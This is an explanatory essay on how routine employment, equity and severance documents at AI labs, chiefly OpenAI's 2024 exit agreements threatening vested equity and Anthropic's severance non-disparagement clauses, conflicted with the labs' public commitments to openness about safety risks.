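# How routine legal and HR documents can contradict an AI lab's stated safety values

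## What these documents are and how a conflict can arise without a decision

AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, publish statements of what they value. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both written that their technology carries serious risks and that their staff should be free to raise concerns about it. As employers, these companies also issue offer letters, secrecy agreements, share plans, handbooks and exit agreements. Lawyers and human resources (HR) staff, whose task is to protect the company, prepare most of these documents from templates, changing only the names, dates and sums for each person. The documents sometimes forbid or punish conduct that the lab publicly asks for, and this can happen without anyone at the lab deciding that it should.

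Contracts that a lab's leaders negotiate one at a time, such as a deal with a military customer, are a separate subject. They can also conflict with a stated value, but somebody weighed the terms and chose them.

### The values at stake

Openness about risk is the safety value that a badly chosen clause can most easily contradict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, commits it to making its published risk reports "direct, candid, and informative". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more broadly in *Our principles* (2026) that "we deserve an enormous amount of scrutiny". Useful scrutiny requires people who know how the company works, and outside the company those are mostly former employees.

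Labs also promise staff the freedom to raise concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority". OpenAI lists regulators, law enforcement, legislators and similar public bodies as outside authorities. It does not list journalists, and it gives "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Anthropic has committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that could "impede or discourage" people from publicly raising safety concerns.

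The priority of safety over profit is harder to define. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own.) It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. Altman's 2026 principles don't mention fiduciary duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes a milder legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A bonus plan that paid only for revenue would flatly contradict a primary duty to humanity, but it is arguable whether it would contradict a duty to balance these interests.

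### One employee's papers

A researcher who joins a lab, stays for four years and leaves will probably encounter six kinds of document, in roughly the following order. Practice varies by company.

| Document | Who usually drafts it | Who signs | When she first sees it | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer letter | HR, from counsel's template | She and a manager or HR officer | Before accepting the job | Pay, title, start date, a line on equity, a list of other papers to sign |
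| Confidentiality agreement | Company counsel or an outside law firm | She and the company | With the offer or on the first day | Duties of secrecy, ownership of inventions |
| Equity plan and grant agreement | An outside law firm | She accepts the grant, often online | Around or after the start date | Number of shares or units, the schedule for earning them, what happens on leaving |
| Staff policies | HR, compliance and legal staff | Often nobody; she may tick a box | In the first weeks, with later revisions | Rules of conduct, channels for complaints, discipline |
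| Severance agreement | HR, from counsel's template | She and the company | When a layoff or agreed departure comes up | Money or benefits in return for promises |
| General release | Counsel, as a template | She and the company | In the last days of the job, or after | Surrender of legal claims, often with promises of silence |

Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units, and vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, typically by staying long enough. While the company is private, she cannot sell her equity on a stock exchange, so she waits for a tender offer, which is an organised opportunity for holders to sell. In a clawback, the company takes back pay or equity that an employee has already earned. Such conditions can go unnoticed in a grant agreement for years because they only matter when an employee leaves.

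A non-compete clause, which bans someone from working for a rival for a set time after they leave, can appear in several of these documents and in contracts with people who were never employees. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), a standard form the company publishes, bars contractors from doing similar work for another frontier AI company for six months after the contract ends, or for the length of the contract if that was shorter.

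Severance agreements exist mainly to prevent lawsuits. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, explains in *Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* that many employers try to minimise that risk by offering departing staff money or benefits in exchange for a release of legal claims. The trade publication HR Daily Advisor, drawing on the same guidance, adds that the employer must give something of value that the employee does not already receive. Someone who turns down ordinary severance therefore forgoes an extra payment, whereas someone who turns down a release tied to vested equity, as in OpenAI's exit papers, risks losing what she has already earned.

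The documents also refer to one another. The general release that OpenAI (2024) prepared for departing staff included the confidentiality agreement from the employee's first day as an exhibit and cited the unit grant agreements from the years between. The researcher therefore has to reread her original confidentiality agreement to know what she is agreeing to when she leaves.

Employees sometimes promise silence when they join a company, not only when they leave. Many staff at Google DeepMind's London lab agreed not to criticise the company as a condition of being hired, according to *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал that drew on reporting by The Washington Post.

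### Secrecy, criticism and exceptions

Three kinds of clause do most of the work in these disputes. The wording below is invented, but lawyers would recognise it.

- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA): "The Employee will not disclose Confidential Information, or the terms of this Agreement, to any third party."
- A non-disparagement clause: "The Employee will not make any statement that could harm the reputation of the Company or its officers."
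- A carve-out, which exempts something from the other clauses: "Nothing in this Agreement prevents the Employee from reporting a possible violation of law to a government agency."

An NDA covers information only while it is secret. Anthropic's contractor form has the usual limits. Its definition of confidential information excludes anything that is publicly available, or that the contractor lawfully got from someone else or developed independently. The duty of confidentiality ends five years after the contract takes effect.

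A non-disparagement clause restricts statements based on their effect, and none of those limits applies. Suppose the researcher, a year after leaving, reads a risk report on the lab's own website and writes that its tests were too weak to support the conclusion. She has kept to the NDA because she revealed nothing confidential, but she has probably broken the non-disparagement clause. Defamation law already gives a company a remedy against false statements of fact that damage it, so the clause mostly adds control over opinions and true statements.

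A lab can have a good defence of strict secrecy but not of a ban on criticism. On the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still bans. That position is coherent, since stolen model designs could themselves be a safety problem. Ordinary employers also have a case for non-disparagement terms, because a company often cannot answer a dismissed employee's public account without exposing private facts about colleagues or inviting a lawsuit. But the standard wording treats a warning about a model the same way as a grievance about a manager.

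The words "or the terms of this Agreement" in the invented NDA are easy to miss, but they keep the arrangement secret. A journalist who hears nothing from a former employee cannot tell whether the employee is content or contractually barred from speaking, and former colleagues cannot learn what terms they will face when they leave.

Carve-outs help less than they seem to because drafters usually model them on protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* recounts a 2024 open letter in which a group of AI company employees objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The invented carve-out above would not cover the researcher who thinks the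 lab's tests are weak but legal. Some forms offer even less. Anthropic's contractor agreement permits disclosures required by a law or court order, normally with notice to Anthropic, but doesn't mention voluntary reports to a regulator. Statutes may protect such a report anyway, but a contractor would have to know about that protection.

### How the clause gets into the file

The process starts when somebody asks counsel for exit papers that lower the company's legal risk. Former employees can sue, leak or attack the company in the press, and good papers make all of this less likely. When the goal is only to lower legal risk, silence looks like a benefit with no drawbacks.

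Counsel then starts from a template, perhaps from an outside firm or a previous job. Standard severance letters for start-ups commonly contain both a non-disparagement clause and a promise to keep the agreement confidential, so a lawyer can include both without deciding to. Real documents show signs of this copying. OpenAI's release has two numbered paragraphs marked as intentionally blank. It also has the employee agree not to interfere with "portfolio companies", a term for businesses that an investment fund owns, though this is weak evidence of copying because OpenAI has had its own start-up fund. Anthropic published its contractor form with the words "link to be added" where the address of its code of conduct should be.

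The best-known study of why experienced lawyers leave doubtful text in place is *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013), which examines the pari passu clause in government bonds. The clause, whose name is Latin for "in equal step", had been standard in these contracts for over a century, although few lawyers could say what it did. In September 2000 the hedge fund Elliott Associates, which held unpaid Peruvian debt, persuaded a Brussels judge to block Peru's payments to other creditors by arguing that the clause obliged Peru to pay Elliott a proportional share at the same time. The lawyers who drafted such contracts thought this reading was plainly wrong, and a sentence or two of new text could have ruled it out in future bonds.

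That made a good test because the fault was known and easy to fix, and the highly paid drafters had every reason to fix it. Gulati and Scott went through more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts, according to the publisher's description at Agenda Bookshop, and conducted over two hundred interviews, according to an endorsement on the Chicago Reference page. They found no attempt to clarify the clause in more than 90% of the contracts issued after the ruling.

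They also asked the drafters why. "No one pays that much attention to the minute details like this," one lawyer says in the book's opening chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*. The lawyer's firm had software that let a junior colleague generate a contract in three and a half minutes, which gave the book its title. Others gave more elaborate reasons: a change might lead courts to apply the bad reading to older bonds, or investors might pay less for a bond with unfamiliar wording. Gulati and Scott compared these answers with the case law, the contracts and bond prices, and concluded that no existing theory explained what they saw. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, a related paper by Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, reported that lawyers often explain terms nobody understands by telling stories about where they came from.

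Gulati and Scott blamed the business model of large law firms. These firms depend on a high volume of work and don't pay for research that they can't bill to a client. A lawyer who uses the same clause as everyone else is safe from blame if it fails, and the litigators who see clauses fail rarely work with the people who write them. Drafters also dislike explaining a correction to clients who are still bound by the old version. An AI lab faces a similar problem when it deletes a clause from its exit template, because it has to decide what to tell everyone who has already signed the old one.

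Adams (2014), in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, accepted Gulati and Scott's facts but not their explanation. Adams argued that one clause in one kind of contract is weak support for a general theory, and that only 16% of American lawyers in private practice worked at firms with more than 100 lawyers in 2005. Adams's simpler explanation was that drafters copy wholesale. Most have neither the time nor the expertise to revisit what they copy, and they assume that text which apparently worked last time will work again. Bad consequences are rare and come late, so drafters learn little from them. Adams also defended the contract-generating software because a central system makes it easier to correct a clause everywhere at once, a point Gulati and Scott had conceded.

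Adams's version fits AI labs better, because company lawyers and HR staff handle these documents in bulk and their incentives have little in common with those of a Wall Street bond practice. Neither work dealt with employment contracts, though. Any employment lawyer knows what a non-disparagement clause is for, whereas nobody knew what pari passu was for. The inertia still carries over, because if drafters leave alone a clause that endangers their own client, they have even less reason to change one that protects it.

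The agreement gives the lab the researcher's silence and gives her a payment that she would rather not put at risk. Her remaining colleagues, regulators and the public lose information they might have used, perhaps even if the company never enforces the clause. They might resist it if they were involved, but they aren't parties to the agreement, and if its terms are secret they don't know there is anything to object to.

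That leaves review inside the company, where each reviewer checks only part of the document. HR checks the names and dates, counsel checks whether a court would enforce the text, and finance checks the sum. The safety staff, who know the public commitments best, may first see an exit agreement when they resign. Anthropic's policy is a partial exception because it makes one officer responsible for reviewing "major contracts", such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A severance letter for one engineer is unlikely to count as major, which may be why Anthropic deals with non-disparagement in a separate commitment.

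### Unread, unquestioned or wanted

When such a clause becomes public, critics tend to assume the company intended it, while the company usually says it was an oversight. There are at least three possible explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

Perhaps nobody with authority read the clause. If so, one would expect stock wording, fragments left over from other companies' forms, and quick removal once somebody points out the problem. Or someone may have read it and seen no conflict. A lawyer can know what a non-disparagement term does, consider it routine, and never think of the lab's statements about openness. It would suggest this explanation if someone had kept adding exceptions to match new statutes but left safety criticism forbidden, because that person was maintaining the text. A third possibility is that someone wanted the clause. Signs of that would be terms harsher than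 the market standard, short deadlines, pressure on people who hesitate, and refusal to drop the clause when an employee asks.

The explanations call for different remedies. An audit of documents will catch a clause that nobody had read, but it will miss one that its readers think harmless unless the auditor also has the lab's public commitments to compare it with. An audit achieves little against a clause that the leadership wants unless someone can overrule the leadership. The explanation can also change over time, since a clause included by accident is no longer an accident once an employee has objected to it and the company has kept it.

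Altman said he had been unaware of OpenAI's terms against criticism, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* noted that he had signed contracts that allowed the practice. A signature shows only that the signatory had the chance to read the document and took responsibility for it, which is compatible with all three explanations.

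## OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI used a set of papers for departing staff that included the contracts Altman had signed. Under them, departing employees had to either promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, obtained the papers and published the main ones, so this is a rare case that outsiders can check against the actual wording.

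### The papers in the order a leaver met them

OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. Each unit entitled its holder to part of the company's future profits, up to a cap. Staff held the units through a separate company, Aestas Management Company, LLC, and could normally sell them only in a tender offer organised by OpenAI. Piper reported in Vox that employees often expected equity to make up most of their pay. They tended to regard vested units as theirs, like salary already paid.

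Suppose the researcher from the previous section had worked at OpenAI. Around the time she joined, she would have received a unit grant agreement. Section 4 required anyone who left with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep them. A release ordinarily waives only claims over things that have already happened. If she read section 4 closely, she could reasonably think that she would have to sign such a waiver when she left, and that she would lose nothing by signing unless she had a grievance worth suing over.

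According to Vox, the agreements that governed the holding companies repeated the 60-day rule and let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. They also gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer, which mattered because the units had hardly any other market. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later led research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, she wrote that OpenAI had not let her donate her units or give them to a colleague, but she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take them back or stop her selling them.

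One of these agreements, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), opens with a notice, headed "important", that puts the mission of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of any obligation to make a profit. AGI is AI that can do most work at least as well as people. A source close to the company complained to Vox that documents meant to put this mission first had instead set up several ways to retaliate against critics.

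Years later the researcher resigns and receives a letter. The version OpenAI used in 2024 is courteous and mostly practical, with instructions for returning her laptop, claiming expenses and continuing her health insurance. The middle of the letter includes a reminder that anyone with vested units is "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The letter does not mention criticism or a duty of silence.

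The release has 25 numbered paragraphs, only some of which deal with legal claims. Under paragraph 1, the researcher keeps her vested units in return for signing and receives nothing else. In paragraph 14, she agrees not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also protects the company's officers, directors and investors, and has no end date. Paragraph 10 requires her to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She may show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she is liable if any of these people disclose the terms.

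Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the units she had kept, together with damages and its legal fees. Signing therefore let her keep her equity when she left, but she could still lose it for as long as the agreement lasted.

She could still file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, and paragraph 14 preserved any rights under federal labour law that she could not sign away. But the claims she gave up in paragraph 6 included claims about whistleblowing, so she surrendered, as far as the law allowed, the right to sue over any retaliation she had already suffered. She also could not warn the public of a danger in terms that damaged the company.

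### Why no single paper showed the whole effect

Anyone who read only one of these papers would have missed something essential. The grant agreement contained the penalty for not signing a release, but the company supplied the text of that release later. The release contained the promise of silence, but its first paragraph described the equity as something the employee would receive and did not mention the 60-day rule that put it at risk. The holding companies' agreements gave OpenAI control over sales, and an employee had little reason to study them before she wanted to sell. The letter cited the other papers, but a reader would have had to look up each reference to see how they worked together.

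An employee who worked this out, usually in her last week, then had to decide whether to sign, and signing bound her to keep it secret. Paragraph 10 required her to keep secret the agreement's terms and the sum involved, but not its existence. A former employee who said "I am not allowed to criticise OpenAI" would still have revealed a term.

Whether OpenAI could make vested equity depend on silence depended on what "release" meant in section 4. If OpenAI could put whatever it liked into the release, then employees had never owned their vested units, because the company could always have demanded something intolerable in exchange. If the word meant only an ordinary waiver of claims, OpenAI was entitled to that waiver but had no right to demand silence as well. The company's best reply would be that the units had been conditional from the start, so keeping them was a real benefit in exchange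 for the departing employee's promises, but that argument still needs the broad reading of section 4. Barnes wrote that, according to legal advice she received later, the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, though few departing employees could have been confident of that at the time.

People also disagreed about how much the release prohibited. In paragraph 14, the employee promised not to disparage OpenAI or "interfere" with its relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* first described the interference clause as a ban on almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been subject to one of these agreements, thought it was meant only to stop people from poaching the company's business relationships, and the post later added a note that he might be right. A former employee who misread the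 clause risked losing her equity.

### Seven days to sign

The grant agreement gave an employee 60 days to sign the release, but under paragraph 24, the release became void unless she signed it within seven. If she missed that deadline, she would have needed a new copy from OpenAI before the 60 days ran out, and she had no guarantee of getting one.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the release. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book". Vox asked four specialists in employment and labour law whether this was standard in the industry. One of them, the California lawyer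 Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Paragraph 9 had the employee confirm that she was signing voluntarily and without duress, and that she either had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one. Someone with a week to find an employment lawyer who understood profit participation units might not have described her situation that way.

One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that no longer threatened to cancel his units, but said that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat was easier to carry out, because OpenAI could exclude him from a sale just by leaving him off the list, whereas cancelling his units would have meant taking his property and perhaps defending that before an arbitrator. As Piper pointed out, OpenAI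 could exclude him and still say truthfully that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

Most departing employees signed the agreement. Fortune (2024) reproduced a post by a former employee who had left about a year earlier and said they agreed to the terms only because they feared losing their equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, did not sign the exit agreement. Press reports put his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and he had to decide without knowing whether the company would carry out its threat.

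If the equity is worth V and the chance that OpenAI cancels it is p, the expected cost of refusing to sign is p × V. With V rounded up to $2 million and a 25% chance of cancellation, that comes to $500,000. A departing employee also risked being excluded from tender offers. If there was an even chance that OpenAI would bar the employee from selling units it hadn't cancelled, and units the employee couldn't sell were worth half as much to them, this second risk adds (1 − p) × 0.5 × 0.5 × V. All of these probabilities are illustrative, including the ones in the table, and nobody has published Kokotajlo's own estimates.

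| Assumed chance of cancellation | Expected cost from cancellation alone | Expected cost with possible exclusion from tenders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $575,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 | $875,000 |
| 75% | $1,500,000 | $1,625,000 |

The leaver in the top row was almost certain that the threat to cancel equity was a bluff, but still faced an expected loss of more than half a million dollars, nearly all of it from the company's power over equity sales. A promise not to cancel equity would have done little for this person without a promise about tender offers.

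Expected cost also understates the pressure on anyone whose savings are concentrated in one company. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). For someone in that position, a 25% chance of losing all of that equity is a good deal worse than certainly losing a quarter of it.

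A departing employee had no good way to estimate p either. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. If so, the historical rate of cancellation was zero, but only the company knew that. The rate also meant little because so few people had refused to sign.

Kokotajlo could weigh the cost of not signing against his freedom to criticise the company, but most of the benefit of that freedom goes to other people. An employee who considered only her own interests would probably sign in every row of the table. So the arrangement could work for years without OpenAI carrying out a single threat, and it was likely to become public only when somebody was willing to accept that cost mainly for other people's benefit.

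### How the terms became public

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI systems, announced they were leaving. Outsiders speculated about the reasons, but former staff said very little. Piper's first article, published on 17 May, offered an explanation for the silence. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a passage in which Piper wrote that she had seen an exit agreement forbidding former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

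Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a slightly different account in a message leaked to Vox. Kwon wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for how long it had lasted. On 22 May, Piper published a second article with the documents, including their signature pages.

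### What the signatures prove

Four executives' signatures appear across three different documents. Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, and Kwon signed the exit letter containing the 60-day sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents as chief executive on 10 April 2023. Piper found three signatures on the last page of those documents, all of them Altman's.

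Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. That is possible, but his signature is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. He signed a long corporate agreement a year before the dispute, probably on the advice of lawyers, and chief executives often sign such papers without reading every clause. The three signatures on one page are consistent with his signing for several related companies at one sitting. His signature doesn't show that he knew what HR was telling people who resigned, which is the most natural meaning of "this was happening". However, the agreement did contain the power to cancel vested equity, so even if he didn't know about it, he had personally approved it.

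The letter is harder to explain away because it is short, its sentence about equity is in plain English, and it gives Kwon's title as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The letter is from 2024, but in May of that year Vox described Kwon as chief strategy officer. An outdated title would be consistent with HR reusing the form without sending it back to Kwon each time, although Kwon may have changed jobs that spring or held both posts. Lightcap's case is similar. The first term of the release makes keeping vested units conditional on signing, so anyone who read half a page would have seen it, but a chief operating officer may sign standard departure papers in batches.

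Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress caused but did not answer the question. Drafts, instructions to outside lawyers or internal emails about particular leavers would be far better evidence than signatures of how the clauses got there and whether Altman knew.

The release looks like a document that people copied and patched. Paragraph 11, for instance, mentions "non-competition" obligations set out in the agreement, but no paragraph contains any, as one would expect if nobody senior had read it carefully. The representative who wrote of doing things "by the book" seems to have regarded the terms as routine. But after a lawyer objected, someone replaced the threat of cancellation with a threat about tender offers. That person had read the papers closely and looked for another way to get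 the signature, so at least one person at OpenAI, or advising it, wanted the clause to work. Vox could not establish who authorised the change.

### The memo of 23 May

The day after the documents appeared, OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones, according to a report by CNBC, which had seen the memo, carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI acknowledged that former employees might have been told when they left that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause to keep their vested units. It said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms, which restrict former staff from recruiting OpenAI's people or approaching its business partners. A spokesperson said the company was removing non-disparagement clauses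 from its standard exit papers and apologised for not changing the language sooner.

This went well beyond Altman's first statement, in which he invited worried former employees to contact him individually, but it still had gaps.

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The exception had a reason, since each side had made the other a promise, but OpenAI could have freed the other party while keeping its own promise. Senior people with lawyers tend to negotiate mutual terms. Piper thought the exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI, and Hilton guessed it applied to them and perhaps a handful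 of other high-ranking people. They would be among the people who knew most about how OpenAI's leadership made decisions.

The wording also varied by recipient. Some former staff quoted emails in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is a statement about its plans. Others received emails that released them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but left the rest in force. Barnes called hers an informal notice and noted that its legal status was unclear. Paragraph 19 of the release allowed changes to the agreement only in a writing signed by both parties. OpenAI would have had great difficulty suing a critic after sending such an email, but a cautious person might still have wanted a countersignature.

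The agreement also had a secrecy clause. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and staff had no equity to lose, received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but did not mention confidentiality. The former employee wanted to announce the release but realised that this would reveal an agreement whose terms were still secret. HR gave permission when asked, but someone who hadn't thought to ask would have kept quiet about the release.

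The memo also did not cover tender offers. OpenAI's spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", but this did not address the threat to restrict their access to the offers.

### How many people signed, and how many OpenAI released

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* was an attempt by outsiders to find out which former staff were still bound. Using a list of former staff that it acknowledged was incomplete, the post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such exit agreements since at least 2017. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The post counted seven people in total who had publicly reported not being subject to the terms. It named Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, and three others who either had not signed or had never been offered the agreement.

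"Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI" expressed most concern about former employees who had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation, where other people rely on their judgement of OpenAI. It proposed a remedy borrowed from internet companies, the "warrant canary", which is a statement on a website that the company has never received a secret government demand for its users' data. If such a demand arrives, the company removes the statement, and readers can draw their own conclusion. The post similarly asked every former employee who was free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

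Piper answered in the comments that OpenAI had released former employees widely. About half a dozen who had talked to her before the memo told her afterwards that they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. They had no obvious feature in common that would explain why OpenAI would release them but not most others. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the email, except where the clause was mutual. People who had left before 2019 did not always get an email, but those who wrote to HR were reliably released. A critic replied that people who were still bound could not say so. Piper thought that some of them would have contacted her anonymously, as others had before.

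Piper's evidence is better than the count. The figure of 500 is an estimate of how many people may have signed, and several people originally identified as working in policy or evaluation had never done so. The five public confirmations are a poor guide to how many private ones there were. Hilton, who had received a release himself, gave ordinary reasons for not posting about it: some people were still thinking about what to say, some didn't want to be linked to a public controversy, and many didn't want to criticise their old employer anyway. Still, Piper heard only from people willing to talk to a reporter, and those in the most sensitive jobs were the ones who stayed quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full list of the people it released and the wording it used.

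### What later testimony added

In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Markov attached a sworn declaration to the brief. Goldman quoted the declaration's central charge, that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them. According to Futurism, Markov based this charge on an all-staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing of the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with Altman's signature. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

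Markov's declaration is evidence of what Altman told staff, but its evidence of what Altman knew is the same signature everyone else had seen. Although Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made the declaration, he told Fortune that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, which is a reason to take him seriously. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief because it consisted of factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions then before her.

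The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about whether he had been deceptive in business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Former board members testified about Altman's honesty in connection with his brief dismissal in 2023, and DW reported that Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. This testimony concerned his character in general and did not establish who had known about the exit terms. In May the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was based on the statute of limitations, as the National Law Review explained, so the trial ended without a ruling on the underlying allegations. More than two years after the documents came out, the signatures and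 Kwon's message are still the best public evidence of who knew about the terms.

### Equity and sales since the memo

Former employees kept pressing OpenAI about tender offers because the memo had not changed the company's power over those offers. In June 2024 one of them asked whether the company would exclude people from tenders under any circumstances, and whether it would ever force them to sell their units back. CNBC (2024) reported that he had not received a response, though OpenAI told CNBC it was answering individual inquiries. An employee who had just resigned wrote in an internal channel that they felt "shocked and angered" by the news about clawbacks.

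Later that month OpenAI changed its rules for tender offers. According to CNBC (2024), former employees had typically sold months after current employees, and in at least two tenders they could sell no more than $2 million worth of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Under the new policy both groups would have the same limit. OpenAI also withdrew a provision that some holders feared would let it buy back their units at any time, at its own discretion, for "fair market value". Current employees would apparently still have priority if holders offered more units than buyers wanted, according to a summary of the CNBC report on the site Best of AI.

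The next large sale, in December 2024, took place under the looser rules. Fortune (2024) noted that earlier tenders had penalised former employees who went to competitors, whereas this one was potentially open even to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, if he still held any OpenAI shares. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that in August 2025 current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of stock together at a company valuation of $500 billion. That October the units became standard equity when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

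So the company appears to have kept its promise of equal access, and the discrimination that made the 2024 threat believable has mostly gone, but the company still controls sales. In a July notice, OpenAI (2025) reminded holders that they could not transfer equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without it would be void. Private companies commonly impose such limits to control who their shareholders are, and the notice was aimed at firms that marketed unauthorised stakes to investors. But the limits also let OpenAI decide when a former employee can turn her equity into money. Its later policy on raising concerns protects people who report problems but does not guarantee them a place in the next tender.

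Fortune (2026) interviewed a former researcher named Ho in July 2026. He had just started a company and was trying not to think about the vested OpenAI equity he still couldn't sell. A stock market listing would let people like him sell without OpenAI's help once any initial restrictions on sales ended. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but according to CTech, it was reported later that month to be considering a delay and has since turned to another tender offer.

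## Anthropic's standard severance agreements

Anthropic also had some departing employees promise not to criticize it, but it paid them new money in return. Until mid-2024, its severance agreements included a non-disparagement clause by default, as did some of its employment contracts outside the United States. At least one agreement also required the signer to keep the clause secret. Anthropic has said it never tied such promises to vested equity, and even the critic who exposed the practice knew of no case in which it had.

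Under OpenAI's papers, people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, whereas someone who refused Anthropic's terms lost only the severance. Suppose the researcher from the earlier sections earns $300,000 a year and Anthropic offers her three months' pay to sign. Refusing costs her $75,000, and she knows that before she decides.

The employment contracts are harder to defend on this ground. A new recruit usually can't turn down one clause and keep the job offer, and she doesn't yet know what she might later want to criticise.

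### The exchange of mid-2024

Around the start of July 2024, about six weeks after Vox published OpenAI's papers, Oliver Habryka publicly claimed that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep the agreements secret. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, relied on private information and wouldn't say how many people had signed.

Several current and former staff replied that nobody had offered them such terms. The replies from current staff are weak evidence, because employees see exit papers only when they leave. A reply from someone who left in June 2023 is more informative, and it suggests Anthropic did not ask everyone to accept the terms. Companies typically offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who resigned might never have seen the clause.

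Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, answered within days in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *AI #72*. McCandlish confirmed that the company had used non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and wrote that this routine use "conflicts with our mission". He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. Because McCandlish had posted from a new account, another cofounder, Jack Clark, confirmed on X that this was Anthropic's official position.

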